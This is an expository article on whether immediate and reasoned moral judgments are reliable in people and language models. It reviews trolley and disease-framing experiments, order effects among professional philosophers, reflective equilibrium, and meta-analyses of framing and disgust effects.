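# Reliability of immediate and reasoned moral judgments in people and language models

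## What it means for a moral judgment to be reliable

A moral judgment is a verdict on whether an act is right, wrong or permissible. People make such judgments immediately or after thinking. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also answer immediately or write out some reasoning first. Either way, the answer may change with things that have no bearing on the morality of the case, such as which of two stories came first or whether the question was worded in terms of killing one person or saving five. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have run experiments to find out how often this happens and whether thinking helps.

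Many of these experiments use the same question. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and pulling a lever would divert it to a side track, where it would kill one. Is it permissible to pull the lever? In the experiment reported in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 66 percent of people who answered under time pressure favoured saving the five, against 59 percent of those who had to wait first. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, once with their reasoning switched off (or nearly off) and once with it on. All five instant answers were "permissible", and the lever case is not among the four in which Madur found that the models agreed in their instant answers but disagreed after reasoning.

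Across all the dilemmas in the human experiment, the difference was small (48.6 against 45.3 percent) and not statistically significant, so the lever question is weak evidence that reflection makes people a little more reluctant to sacrifice the one. Even if the difference on that question is real, and some people would have answered otherwise with more time, the percentages don't show whether the extra time improved their answers. The models' unanimity is also weak evidence that reflection has no effect on them. Madur points out that cases like this one fill textbooks and blogs that almost certainly went into the training data, so the models may simply be repeating the standard answer.

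### Immediate and reasoned judgments

An immediate moral judgment is made without deliberation, and a reasoned one is made after it. Experimenters can't observe deliberation directly, so they make it harder or easier and see whether people's judgments change. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies of this kind with about 14,000 participants. Some experimenters set a time limit or a compulsory wait. Others tire people out beforehand, tell them to think carefully, or give them a second task to do while they judge, such as holding a pattern of dots in memory. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes an intrusive second task, in which the dilemma appeared on screen character by character while digits streamed past underneath, and participants had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. Schwitzgebel and Cushman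 (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, instead tried to increase deliberation by forcing a delay and encouraging participants to consider "different variants of the scenario or different ways of describing the case".

These manipulations don't guarantee the kind of answer the experimenter wants. People under time pressure may give an opinion about trolley problems that they formed years ago, and people made to wait may not spend the time thinking about the question. Many of the studies in Rehren's collection did not check whether the manipulation had worked, and in at least two that did, the check failed.

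The distinction between immediate and reasoned judgments is clearer in models than in people. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so an explanation that follows a verdict cannot have shaped it. Researchers can get a reasoned verdict by asking for the explanation first. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used prompts with each order on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Researchers can instead turn on a reasoning mode, as Madur did, which makes a model generate reasoning before it answers without changing its weights (the numbers that training fixed).

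The contrast between immediate and reasoned judgment is only roughly parallel in people and models. A time limit reduces every kind of thought in a person, whereas a model that writes no reasoning text still runs its full network over the question before producing its first word. The amount of reasoning also varies widely between models. In Madur's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent an average of 33 reasoning tokens (word fragments) per question and Qwen3.5-397B spent 2,639, while Gemini 3 Flash had no setting that turned reasoning fully off. In addition, a model trained on decades of philosophy about the lever case can immediately give a conclusion that people reached slowly. A finding that reflection steadies people's judgments therefore would not show that reasoning mode steadies models' judgments, and each needs its own experiments.

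### The trolley cases and the disease case

The lever question is called Switch. In its companion, Push (or Footbridge), there is no lever, and the only way to save the five workers is to push a stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The trade-off in lives is the same, yet Rehren notes that people tend to endorse pulling the lever and reject pushing the stranger. Accepting a harm because it prevents a greater one is a cost–benefit answer, and refusing because the act breaks a moral rule is a rule-based answer. Most people thus give one of each, as did four of the five models in Madur's study when they answered immediately. The fifth, Gemini 3 Flash, answered that the push was permissible too.

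The other recurring case is a choice between two public health programmes, usually called the "Asian disease" problem. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced it in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), which showed that preferences shift predictably with the description of a problem. A disease will kill 600 people if nobody acts. One programme will save 200 for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving none. On average, the second programme also saves 200.

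The same programmes can also be described by how many people die. Under the sure programme 400 people will die, and under the gamble there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will. The outcomes are the same as before, but most people choose the sure programme in the first description and the gamble in the second, according to LibreTexts' *Framing*, a teaching text.

One could dispute whether this is a moral judgment. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a long survey of the experimental literature, leaves out the disease studies on the grounds that people probably give the odd answers because they fail to work through the numbers. That may be right, but people who set health budgets can make the same mistake.

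### Stability and accuracy

A moral judgment is stable if it stays the same when nothing morally relevant has changed, and accurate if it is correct. Stable judgments can be inaccurate. For example, suppose a respondent answers "wrong" to every question about twenty acts, of which ten are plainly wrong and ten, such as returning a lost wallet, are plainly harmless. If the respondent gives the same answers when the questions are reworded, reordered and asked again a week later, the judgments are perfectly stable, but only half of them are accurate.

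Something similar may happen with models. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations on a psychological scale of moral development. People usually score at different stages for different dilemmas, but every model tested argued at nearly the same stage whatever the dilemma, with averages between 5.28 for a case about stolen food and 5.61 for the trolley problem. The paper takes this as a sign that the models were not reasoning about the specific problems. That goes a little far, since a person with firm principles might also argue at the same stage every time. Still, arguing the same way about different questions is clearly not a merit in itself.

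A tester can measure accuracy in arithmetic directly, but moral questions rarely come with an answer key. People agree on easy ones, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, but respondents seldom waver on those. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) observes that there is no broad consensus about which verdicts are true in harder cases. Demaree-Cotton treats reliability as a matter of how likely a belief is to be mistaken, and finds that some mistakes can be detected without knowing the truth, by checking whether a verdict changes with irrelevant factors. These are features of how a question is presented that should make no difference to the verdict, such as the narrator's accent or the wording. Someone who judges it wrong to pull the lever in a trolley case is committed to judging it wrong when a narrator with a Scottish accent tells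 the story. Similarly, a person who calls the act wrong when the question mentions killing the one, but would have called it permissible had the question mentioned saving the five, must be mistaken under one of the two wordings.

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two versions of a question with the same correct answer. Every flipped pair contains at least one error, so with a yes-or-no question the error rate over both versions is at least half the flip rate. If 30 percent of verdicts flip, at least 15 percent of all the verdicts are wrong, whichever answers are correct. But a flip rate of zero is compatible with any error rate, including 100 percent, because both versions can get the same wrong answer. Stability alone therefore can't show that a way of judging is reliable, though instability can count against it. How much such evidence should reduce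 confidence in moral intuitions generally is a further question, which depends on the size of the effects.

The inference also holds only if the two verdicts contradict each other, as "permissible" and "not permissible" do. Choosing the sure programme today and the gamble tomorrow need not be a contradiction if the two are equally good. The difference between the versions must also be morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral claim. One of Madur's test cases asks about a parent who steals food, in three variants meant to differ only in the parent's circumstances. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 excused an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days and a working-class parent with a delayed paycheck, but condemned a middle-class professional who simply did not pay. Madur counts this as inconsistency, but most readers would probably think the model was right, because need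 matters to whether theft is excusable.

### Order, wording and noise

An order effect is a change of verdict caused by the order of the cases or of the answer options. Demaree-Cotton cites an experiment by Haidt and Baron in which Nick, who is selling his Mazda, lies to the buyer, Kathy, about which year's cars have a defect. The two are strangers, acquaintances or friends, depending on the version. Every participant rated all three versions, half beginning with the strangers and half with the friends. Among those who began with the strangers, 88 percent rated the lie as worse between friends, compared with 66 percent of those who began with the friends. A framing effect, by contrast, comes from describing the same facts in different words, as with killing and saving in Switch or the two descriptions of the disease programmes.

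Experimenters can look for either effect in two ways. In a between-subject design, different people see each version, and the experimenter compares the groups. In a within-subject design the same person sees all the versions. (The Mazda experiment has some of both: each person compared friend with stranger, while the two orders went to separate groups.)

Comparing groups that see different wordings keeps people from noticing the manipulation, but it doesn't show whether any individual would change her answer. Demaree-Cotton shows how to estimate the number who would from the group totals. If 90 percent of one group call an act right under one description and 20 percent of another group do so under a second description, then about 70 in every 100 people would have answered differently under the other wording. This is a minimum, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.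 A within-subject design, which gives each person both versions, shows individual changes directly, but people who recognise the question may repeat their earlier answer to look consistent. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of its earlier answers, so researchers can give it every version and compare the results.

A model's verdict can change even when the wording doesn't, because models usually pick their words with some randomness. The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change when the same question is asked again. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured it by running each of 2,939 posts three times, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. GPT-4.1 failed to give the same verdict all three times on 3.9 percent of the posts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 6.2 percent, Qwen2.5-72B on 9.8 percent and DeepSeek V3 on 13.4 percent.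 When the researchers made trivial edits to the posts, DeepSeek V3's verdict changed in 8.2 percent of cases, which is no evidence that the edits mattered, given its noise floor of 13.4 percent. The comparison is loose because the noise floor counts any disagreement among three runs, while the 8.2 percent comes from comparing a single new verdict with the most common of the three. People's answers also vary from one day to the next, and an experiment that asks each question only once cannot distinguish this variation from an effect of the wording.

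### Considered judgments and reflective equilibrium

Philosophers had a reason to prefer slower judgments long before anyone ran these experiments. The classic source is *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), in which John Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests, as inductive logic provides one for weighing evidence. He proposed starting with the verdicts of competent judges, meaning people of ordinary intelligence who know the relevant facts, keep an open mind, watch for their own biases and can imagine having other people's interests.

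For Rawls, even competent judges' verdicts count only under certain conditions. The judge must have nothing to fear from the decision and nothing to gain by it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an everyday one, and the judge must have looked into the facts and heard all sides. She must feel certain of her verdict. Other competent judges, at other times and places, must have decided similar cases the same way. She must also not have derived the verdict from an ethical theory, because Rawls wanted to use these "considered judgments" to test principles, and a judgment deduced from a principle would be useless for testing it.

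He calls such judgments intuitive, but not in the sense of impulsive, since an intuitive judgment may follow a long inquiry. He excludes both snap verdicts and verdicts that someone calculates from a theory after an hour's thought, so his distinction differs from the one between immediate and reasoned judgments. Judgments must also be stable across competent judges. If a third of them decide one way, a third the other way and the rest say they don't know, none of their verdicts qualifies, because it seems unreasonable to trust a judgment on which competent people disagree.

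The 1951 paper's requirement that judgments be about real conflicts excludes every hypothetical case, including trolley problems and imaginary epidemics. Someone who followed the paper strictly could therefore dismiss much of the experimental evidence. Few moral philosophers could consistently do so, since they regularly use trolley cases themselves.

Rawls later simplified the conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a considered judgment in his 1971 account comes from someone with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge rightly. People who are frightened or upset lack the opportunity. In the method called reflective equilibrium, people adjust these judgments and their principles to each other until they agree. Suppose someone approves of pulling the lever in Switch, condemns the push in Push, and is drawn to the principle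 that one should always minimise deaths. The principle fits her first judgment but conflicts with her second, so she can drop the principle, qualify it, or change her mind about the push. In the "wide" version, which Rawls favoured, she also weighs rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and any judgment can be revised.

Reflection can reveal conflicts that repeating the question cannot, because a person may give the same verdict every time and still find that it clashes with a principle they accept on reflection. But reflection does not guarantee truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can meet all of Rawls's conditions and still be confidently and grossly mistaken. It also reports the worry that discarding hesitant judgments could make things worse, because a man with far-right convictions who feels only a faint pull towards equality would lose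 the judgments that might have corrected him. The method also has a practical difficulty, since nobody can think about all the cases at once, and some philosophers have proposed a set sequence for considering them. If earlier cases influence the verdicts on later ones, two people who begin with the same views and reflect on the same cases in different orders could settle on different principles.

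## Professional philosophers judging trolley cases in different orders

Moral philosophers compare cases as part of their work, so one might expect the order of the cases to affect them less than other people. Hardly anyone had tested this until the early 2010s. According to Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, earlier experiments on irrelevant factors had almost exclusively used people without philosophical training. The most popular reply to those experiments was the expertise defence, which holds that philosophers are experts in their field, as lawyers and mathematicians are in theirs, so findings about laypeople need not apply to them.

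Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, argue that this defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, meaning less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors. Some defenders argue only by analogy with other disciplines. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, points out that such an argument needn't name any particular skill that philosophical training improves. That makes the defence harder to refute, but experimenters can still test whether philosophers resist irrelevant factors, which is the part that matters for reliability.

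### Three kinds of case in two orders

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of cases in varying order to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia. Each pair concerned a distinction that philosophers debate.

- Switch and Push differ according to the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. The stranger's body stops the trolley in Push, whereas the death on the side track in Switch does nothing to save the five.
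- Action and omission cases contrast doing harm with allowing it, for example snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer them your own.
- Moral luck cases hold the conduct fixed and vary the result. Two people drive home drunk, and only one of them kills somebody.

All three groups showed order effects of similar size. Among philosophers, 73 percent of those who saw Push first rated Push and Switch the same on a seven-point scale of moral goodness and badness, compared with 54 percent of those who saw Switch first. The effect was no smaller overall among people with a philosophy PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics. Results for the action and omission cases were less consistent, and Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, mentions that the two scenarios of this kind had order effects in opposite directions.

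At the end of the questionnaire, participants said whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Every participant had seen every case by then, but 62 percent of the philosophers who had seen Switch before Push endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, compared with 46 percent of those who had seen Push first. Endorsement was 70 percent when the order of the moral luck cases also favoured treating paired cases differently, and 28 percent when both orders favoured treating them alike. The figures for the ethics PhDs were 62 and 29 percent.

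Schwitzgebel concludes that the order of the cases influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and that they then chose a principle to justify those verdicts. Non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine didn't depend on order in this way, perhaps because many of them failed to connect the abstract question with the trolleys. A reader of his post objected that ethics should proceed by fitting principles to verdicts about cases. Doing so is part of the method of reflective equilibrium, but the 2012 result suggests that the worry about order effects in that method is justified.

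The gap between 70 and 28 percent depends partly on the moral luck cases influencing people's views about double effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had not predicted that influence, which makes the gap less reliable than it looks, so the effect on principles needed a replication.

### The 2015 experiment

In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would reduce the order effect. They emailed members of philosophy departments and comparison departments across the United States, excluding every department they had contacted for the earlier study. The final sample contained 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors specialising in ethics.

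Every participant rated Switch and one other case, which was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, a lever opens a trap door that drops a person into the path of the runaway boxcar. Both Push and Drop involve using the victim as a means, but in Drop nobody touches him. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither good nor bad.

Half the participants were in the reflection group. Their instructions asked them to consider other versions of the case and arguments for and against the action. The forced delay was 15 seconds, but they could take longer. Their median time was 98 seconds on the first trolley case and 66 on the second, about double the control group's 49 and 34 seconds.

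The table gives the percentage who rated both cases the same.

| Pair and participants | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all participants | 24 | 45 |
| Drop and Switch, all participants | 46 | 70 |
| Either pair, professors specialising in ethics | 26 | 56 |
| Either pair, all other philosophers | 42 | 52 |

Philosophers and non-philosophers again showed similar order effects. The sample was large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting even a fairly small difference between them, so this is stronger evidence than most null results. Ethics specialists' judgments shifted more with order than other philosophers' did, but the comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that studying ethics makes people more susceptible to order effects.

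About 77 percent of the philosophers said they were already familiar with the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 20 percent claimed expertise on them, and 40 percent said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than the remaining philosophers. Comparisons among philosophers had less statistical power, so they could have missed a modest reduction, but all the trends were toward larger order effects in these groups.

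Reflection changed people's verdicts. Participants who had to reflect judged Push and Drop more harshly, and 39 percent of them rated their two cases the same, compared with 54 percent of the control group. Whether reflection made the verdicts more accurate depends on whether the cases differ morally, which philosophers disagree about. Reflection did not make the verdicts more stable, since the order effect was about as large with it as without it.

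However, nobody hurried the control group, and their median of 49 seconds left time for some thought about a short story. The experiment therefore compares ordinary consideration, rather than immediate judgment, with about twice as much consideration. Even the longer time, about a minute and a half, is far less than the months a philosopher might spend on a paper.

The table implies a lower limit on error. Participants were 21 percentage points more likely to rate Push and Switch the same when Switch came second, so at least 21 in 100 would have compared the cases differently in the other order. If there is a correct answer about whether the two acts are equally bad, those people would be wrong in one of the two orders, which means at least about 10 percent of all the comparisons were wrong. Disagreement among the participants implies a higher minimum. If the acts do differ, the 24 and 45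 percent who rated them the same in the two orders were mistaken, or about 35 percent on average. If they don't differ, about 65 percent were mistaken. Order is thus a smaller threat to the accuracy of these judgments than the disagreement among highly educated people in either order.

### The disease cases and the principles

After the trolley cases, the same participants chose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble in two emergencies, a disease expected to kill 800 people and a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. The outcomes were described as people saved in one emergency and as people dying in the other. In the first emergency they saw, 32 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned lives saved and 79 percent when they mentioned deaths, compared with 43 and 83 percent of non-philosophers. Philosophers chose the gamble a little less often, but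 the wording influenced them just as much. Reflection, expertise and familiarity with framing effects again did not reduce the effect.

Order mattered here as well. On the second emergency, people's choices moved towards those of people who had seen the opposite wording first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite this as evidence against the psychologist David Mandel's suggestion that people reasonably read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure programme is better when it is described by the number saved. But the words were the same whether an emergency came first or second, so Mandel's reading doesn't explain the effect of order. Experts on framing would presumably also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

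The effect on principles did not replicate. Philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect at nearly the same rate whether they had seen Switch first (59 percent) or second (62 percent). This study put disease cases between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, left out the moral luck cases, and asked half the participants to reflect. Any of these changes could explain the different result. Only 66 philosophers who didn't know the earlier research were in conditions close to those of 2012, too few to settle the matter.

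However, philosophers who had seen Drop were more likely than those who had seen Push to say that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is better than harming them less personally (32 versus 22 percent). The evidence that particular cases can influence philosophers' principles is therefore mixed, but both experiments found that the order of the cases influences their verdicts on them.

### Why Push affects Switch more than Switch affects Push

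Order affects some cases more than others. In the 2015 experiment, the average badness rating for pulling the lever rose from 3.2 (mildly good) when Switch came first to 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. The rating for Push fell only slightly, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 after Switch, and the rating for Drop fell from 4.8 to 4.3. Relative to the spread of people's ratings, the effect on Switch was about twice the effect on Drop and more than three times the effect on Push.

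Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found the same asymmetry in earlier studies mostly designed to test other things. In one by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94 percent of participants accepted pulling the lever when Switch came first, and 78 percent when it followed the footbridge case. Participants accepted the push at similar rates in both orders (46 and 48 percent). Wiegmann and his colleagues suggested that people transfer a strongly negative verdict to a later case they would otherwise have judged more favourably, especially when the two cases are similar.

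To test this, they built a series of five cases, each slightly different from the next. In each, a railway employee called Karl could save three workers by an action that would kill one person. Twenty-five students in Göttingen judged the cases in order from the lever to the push, and another 25 judged them in reverse. On a six-point scale of agreement that Karl should act, agreement averaged 4.08 for the lever case when it came first and 2.68 when it came last. Roughly seven in ten students approved of pulling the lever when that case came first, while roughly seven in ten disapproved when it came last. Agreement with the push averaged 2.16 in both orders.

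The asymmetry came from how often individual students changed their answers. Only three of the 20 students who began by rejecting the push switched to approval at any point in the series, while 11 of the 17 who began by approving of the lever had switched to disapproval by the time they reached the push. The sample was small, and the experiment didn't vary how similar the cases were, so it can't show that the small steps made the effect larger. But small differences in how people used the scale can't easily explain a reversal of the majority view.

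Wiegmann and colleagues offer an explanation they admit is speculative. They suggest that people feel a need to justify prohibitions but not permissions. A parent who forbids a child to play with knives can give a reason, but parents don't explain why a child may breathe. Someone who first judges the push wrong may therefore think of a principle such as "you must not kill an innocent person" and then apply it to the lever. Someone who first judges the lever permissible has no such principle to apply to the push.

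Lanteri and his colleagues proposed an alternative explanation based on emotion. They suggested that pushing a man to his death provokes a strong emotional reaction, which keeps the verdict on Push stable. They argued that this reaction then influences the more detached reasoning people use about the lever, whereas that reasoning does not affect the emotion as strongly. Wiegmann and his colleagues note that the two accounts are compatible, since people may carry a principle over from one case to the next only when a feeling supports it.

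Neither account fits the 2015 results perfectly, because Switch somewhat influenced judgments of the cases that followed it. If judging an act permissible had no effect on later judgments, respondents should not have rated Drop half a point less bad after Switch. Schwitzgebel attributes the effect partly to a wish to be consistent, which seems to fit better. Such a wish would move judgments of the second case towards those of the first, and would do so least where people feel most strongly, as with the push. But the experiment was not designed to separate these explanations, and several combinations of them would fit the same numbers.

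The philosopher Sam Rickless suggested another possibility in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. Pulling the lever is both an action that kills someone and a diversion of an existing threat. People who see Switch first may notice mainly the diversion, while those who have just considered pushing a man may notice mainly the killing. On this account, order changes which features people notice, and all of those features may be morally relevant.

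### Learning from the earlier case

Rickless's suggestion leads to the main objection to treating order effects as errors. Reading Push first might teach people something about Switch, or remind them of a reason against pulling the lever. Changing a verdict for a reason isn't irrational, and neither is wanting to treat similar cases alike. The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood pressed this objection, noting that most of the studies collect each rating before the next case appears and so can't distinguish learning from bias. They added that perception also shows order effects, and nobody takes that as a reason to stop trusting it.

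Schwitzgebel replied in 2015 that professional philosophers were unlikely to have learned anything from a few short stories that would justify changing their minds. This is convincing for participants who already knew the trolley problem, because they knew about Push when they rated Switch, whether or not they had just read it. If a reminder of something they already knew was enough to change their verdict, their considered view was not very stable. Schwitzgebel accepted the point about perception, and said that what matters is how large and how common the effects are. In his own studies, order had shifted opinion by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

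He also appealed to the question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which participants answered after seeing all the cases. By then everyone had had the same chance to learn, so a difference between the groups couldn't come from one group knowing more. The argument is good, but it relies on a difference found in 2012 that the replication did not find. The comparisons of Push with Switch can't replace that evidence, because a person who rates Switch leniently and then reconsiders after seeing Push may end up with the same opinion as someone who saw Push first, even though their recorded ratings differ. An experiment could let people revise all their ratings at the end. If the two groups then agreed, learning would be the better explanation, and if they still disagreed, the effect would be hard to call anything but a bias.

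Regina Rini asked why order affects experts at all, since people who have taught these cases for years should remember what they think of them, whatever the order. Perhaps the philosophers whose answers changed had no settled views, in which case philosophers who do rely on their intuitions would have little reason to worry. The 2015 questions about familiarity and prior opinion were partly meant to address this, and philosophers who claimed stable opinions were as susceptible to order as the rest. Rini was not satisfied, since professionals may be reluctant to describe their own opinions as unstable. That objection is fair, but if people can't or won't say which of their judgments are stable, they can't use their own sense of stability to decide which ones to trust.

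It is also unclear how much these order effects matter outside questionnaires. Wiegmann and colleagues observe that philosophers often discuss many similar cases in a row, but don't have to commit to a verdict on each before seeing the next. In a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman noticed no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusion. Even a strong relationship would have been hard to interpret, because authors usually choose the order after they know what they want to argue.

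### Later tests of the expertise defence

Horvath and Wiegmann tested whether irrelevant factors other than order also influence philosophers. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each adapted from a known bias in judgment. They randomly assigned people to a version meant to raise agreement with a moral claim or one meant to lower it. Across all five scenarios, the manipulation influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger among laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant.

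The philosophers did best on a scenario called Focus. A shark is swimming towards five people, and Carl can divert it by making a noise, which will save them but kill a fisherman. Participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noise, which ended by saying that this would result either in "the five swimmers being saved" or in "the fisherman being killed". The ending significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. The philosophers were clearly susceptible to the wording in the version of the disease case, which produced the largest effect of the five scenarios even though it is the best known.

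Horvath and Wiegmann count Focus as a genuine advantage for the experts. The evidence for it is rather thin. When Schwitzgebel asked whether they had corrected for testing several effects at once, Wiegmann answered that they had not, and that with a correction the disease result would remain significant but the Focus result would not. He still expected it to replicate. (He had also expected philosophers to resist the disease framing, until he learned of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results.)

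Horvath and Wiegmann's experiment also casts doubt on earlier evidence against philosophers' expertise. Tobia and his colleagues had reported that philosophers judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine themselves or someone else performing it. The effect was about as large as in other people, but in the opposite direction. Horvath and Wiegmann tested for it in their fourth scenario, found no significant effect in either group, and suspect that none exists. If they are right, its absence in philosophers is not a sign of expertise, because laypeople don't show it either.

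Only a piecemeal version of the expertise defence survives. Enough experiments might show that philosophers are more reliable than laypeople with respect to a particular factor in a particular kind of case. Horvath and Wiegmann doubt that this would satisfy those who proposed the defence, since a philosopher can't tell without experimental evidence which of her judgments it would cover.

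## The same outcome described as lives saved or as lives lost

An order effect may be a sign of learning, since the first case can teach people something about the next. People have much less to learn when 200 survivors out of 600 are described as 400 deaths, because they can get either number from the other by subtraction. Yet in Tversky and Kahneman's original disease experiment, 72 percent of participants favoured the sure programme when the description gave the number saved, and only 22 percent when it gave the number who would die. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave participants dilemmas with identical outcomes, using "kill" wording for half of them and "save" wording for the rest. The wording strongly influenced the answers.

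To find out how typical such results are, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments from 109 published articles, with 49,564 participants. ("Valence" refers to whether a description is positive or negative.)

### What the meta-analysis included

To qualify, an experiment had to describe a moral scenario positively in one version and negatively in another, with the same expected outcome in both. A study that put five workers on the track in one version and 15 in the other would not qualify, because it changes the facts. Most of the articles compared separate groups of people, but 19 reported experiments that showed both versions to the same people. The moral topics included killing, theft, unequal treatment, lying, disloyalty and cannibalism. McDonald and colleagues left out studies of people's moods and decisions about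 one's own medical treatment, but kept decisions made on behalf of someone else.

Their criteria exclude studies that asked only for a choice or a preference, which seems inconsistent with the data they included. In one of their main comparisons, 116 of the 243 effect sizes came from the original disease problem, which asks people which programme they would favour. Another 91 came from versions with a different number of lives at stake or a different catastrophe, so about 85 percent came from one kind of question. Demaree-Cotton had left the original disease study out of her own review because she considered choosing a course of action different from judging it morally.

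### The size of the effect and its variation

The meta-analysis reports effects as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups' average answers by the spread of answers within the groups. Among between-subject experiments, the pooled effect was 0.50 (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). If opinion is evenly divided overall, an effect of this size means roughly 60 percent choose an option under one wording and 40 percent under the other. Tversky and Kahneman's gap of 50 percentage points was far larger. Later experiments with the same disease problem, unmodified, usually found much smaller effects than theirs, with an average of 0.55.

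The effect varied a great deal. Chance differences between samples don't explain about 80 percent of the variation between results, and the standard deviation of the true effects was about 0.3. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of them lie between −0.1 and 1.1. So the wording probably makes no difference in some scenarios and matters twice as much as average in others.

McDonald and colleagues could explain little of this variation. Students and non-students showed similar effects, as did people tested online and in person. The average effect was slightly larger in scenarios where lives were at risk than in the rest (0.51 versus 0.43), but the difference was not statistically significant, and only 25 effect sizes came from the other scenarios.

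The effect did depend on the scenario, with an average effect size of 0.55 for the original disease problem and 0.46 for all other scenarios. The second group includes modified disease problems, which averaged 0.53, so the remaining 36 effect sizes must have been smaller on average. Simple arithmetic that ignores the studies' different weights puts their average at about 0.3. The evidence that a positive or negative description changes moral judgments in general is therefore weaker than one might expect from the number of participants.

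### Publication bias, and the case of disgust

Journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds a large effect, so the average published effect is too high. McDonald and colleagues found clear signs of this, as small studies with weak effects were scarce and many results lay close to the conventional threshold of statistical significance. They then used trim-and-fill, a method that adds hypothetical missing studies until small studies are as likely to fall below the average as above it. This added 93 studies and reduced the pooled effect to 0.22 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). If opinion is evenly divided overall, an effect of that size means that about 54 percent of people choose a given option under one wording and 46 percent under the other.

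The corrected figure is uncertain. Trim-and-fill assumes that small studies report larger effects because those with weaker results went unpublished, but they might also report larger effects because they use more sensitive scenarios. McDonald and colleagues estimate the effect at between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation, which seems reasonable.

The supposed effect of disgust on moral judgment held up much less well under the same kind of scrutiny. Many researchers had reported that people condemn acts more harshly when something unrelated, such as a bad smell, has disgusted them. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), Landy and Goodwin combined 50 studies, including unpublished ones, and found an average effect of only 0.11, which fell to −0.01 after they corrected for publication bias. They considered even 0.11 an upper limit, because many of the experiments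 had other flaws that could have produced a difference.

Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, also contrasts framing with priming, the supposed influence of small cues such as a hot cup of coffee or a dirty desk. Priming studies in social psychology have repeatedly failed to replicate, while framing studies have replicated. Knobe concludes that people's moral judgments are not easily swayed by their surroundings, and that framing effects need a different explanation. He suggests that people have several intuitions that are each stable but contradict one another. When he reads both versions of the disease problem, the sure programme seems right in one and the gamble in the other, yet he is certain that the right answer is the same in both. He compares this to a visual illusion that persists after one knows it is an illusion.

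If Knobe is right, asking people the same question in the same words many times would produce very consistent answers and would never reveal the problem. But even on his explanation, the judgments can't all be accurate, since at least one of three contradictory intuitions must be false. The verdicts also change between the two wordings. His evidence that one person can have all three intuitions at once is mainly his own reaction to the cases, and experiments that show each wording to a different group can't confirm that claim.

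### The argument from framing to unreliability

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who co-wrote the 2021 meta-analysis, uses framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton quotes his 2008 argument, which is roughly as follows.

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions are not justified without independent confirmation.
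2. Moral intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where they are subject to framing effects.
3. They are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that they are.
5. Therefore, moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without independent confirmation.

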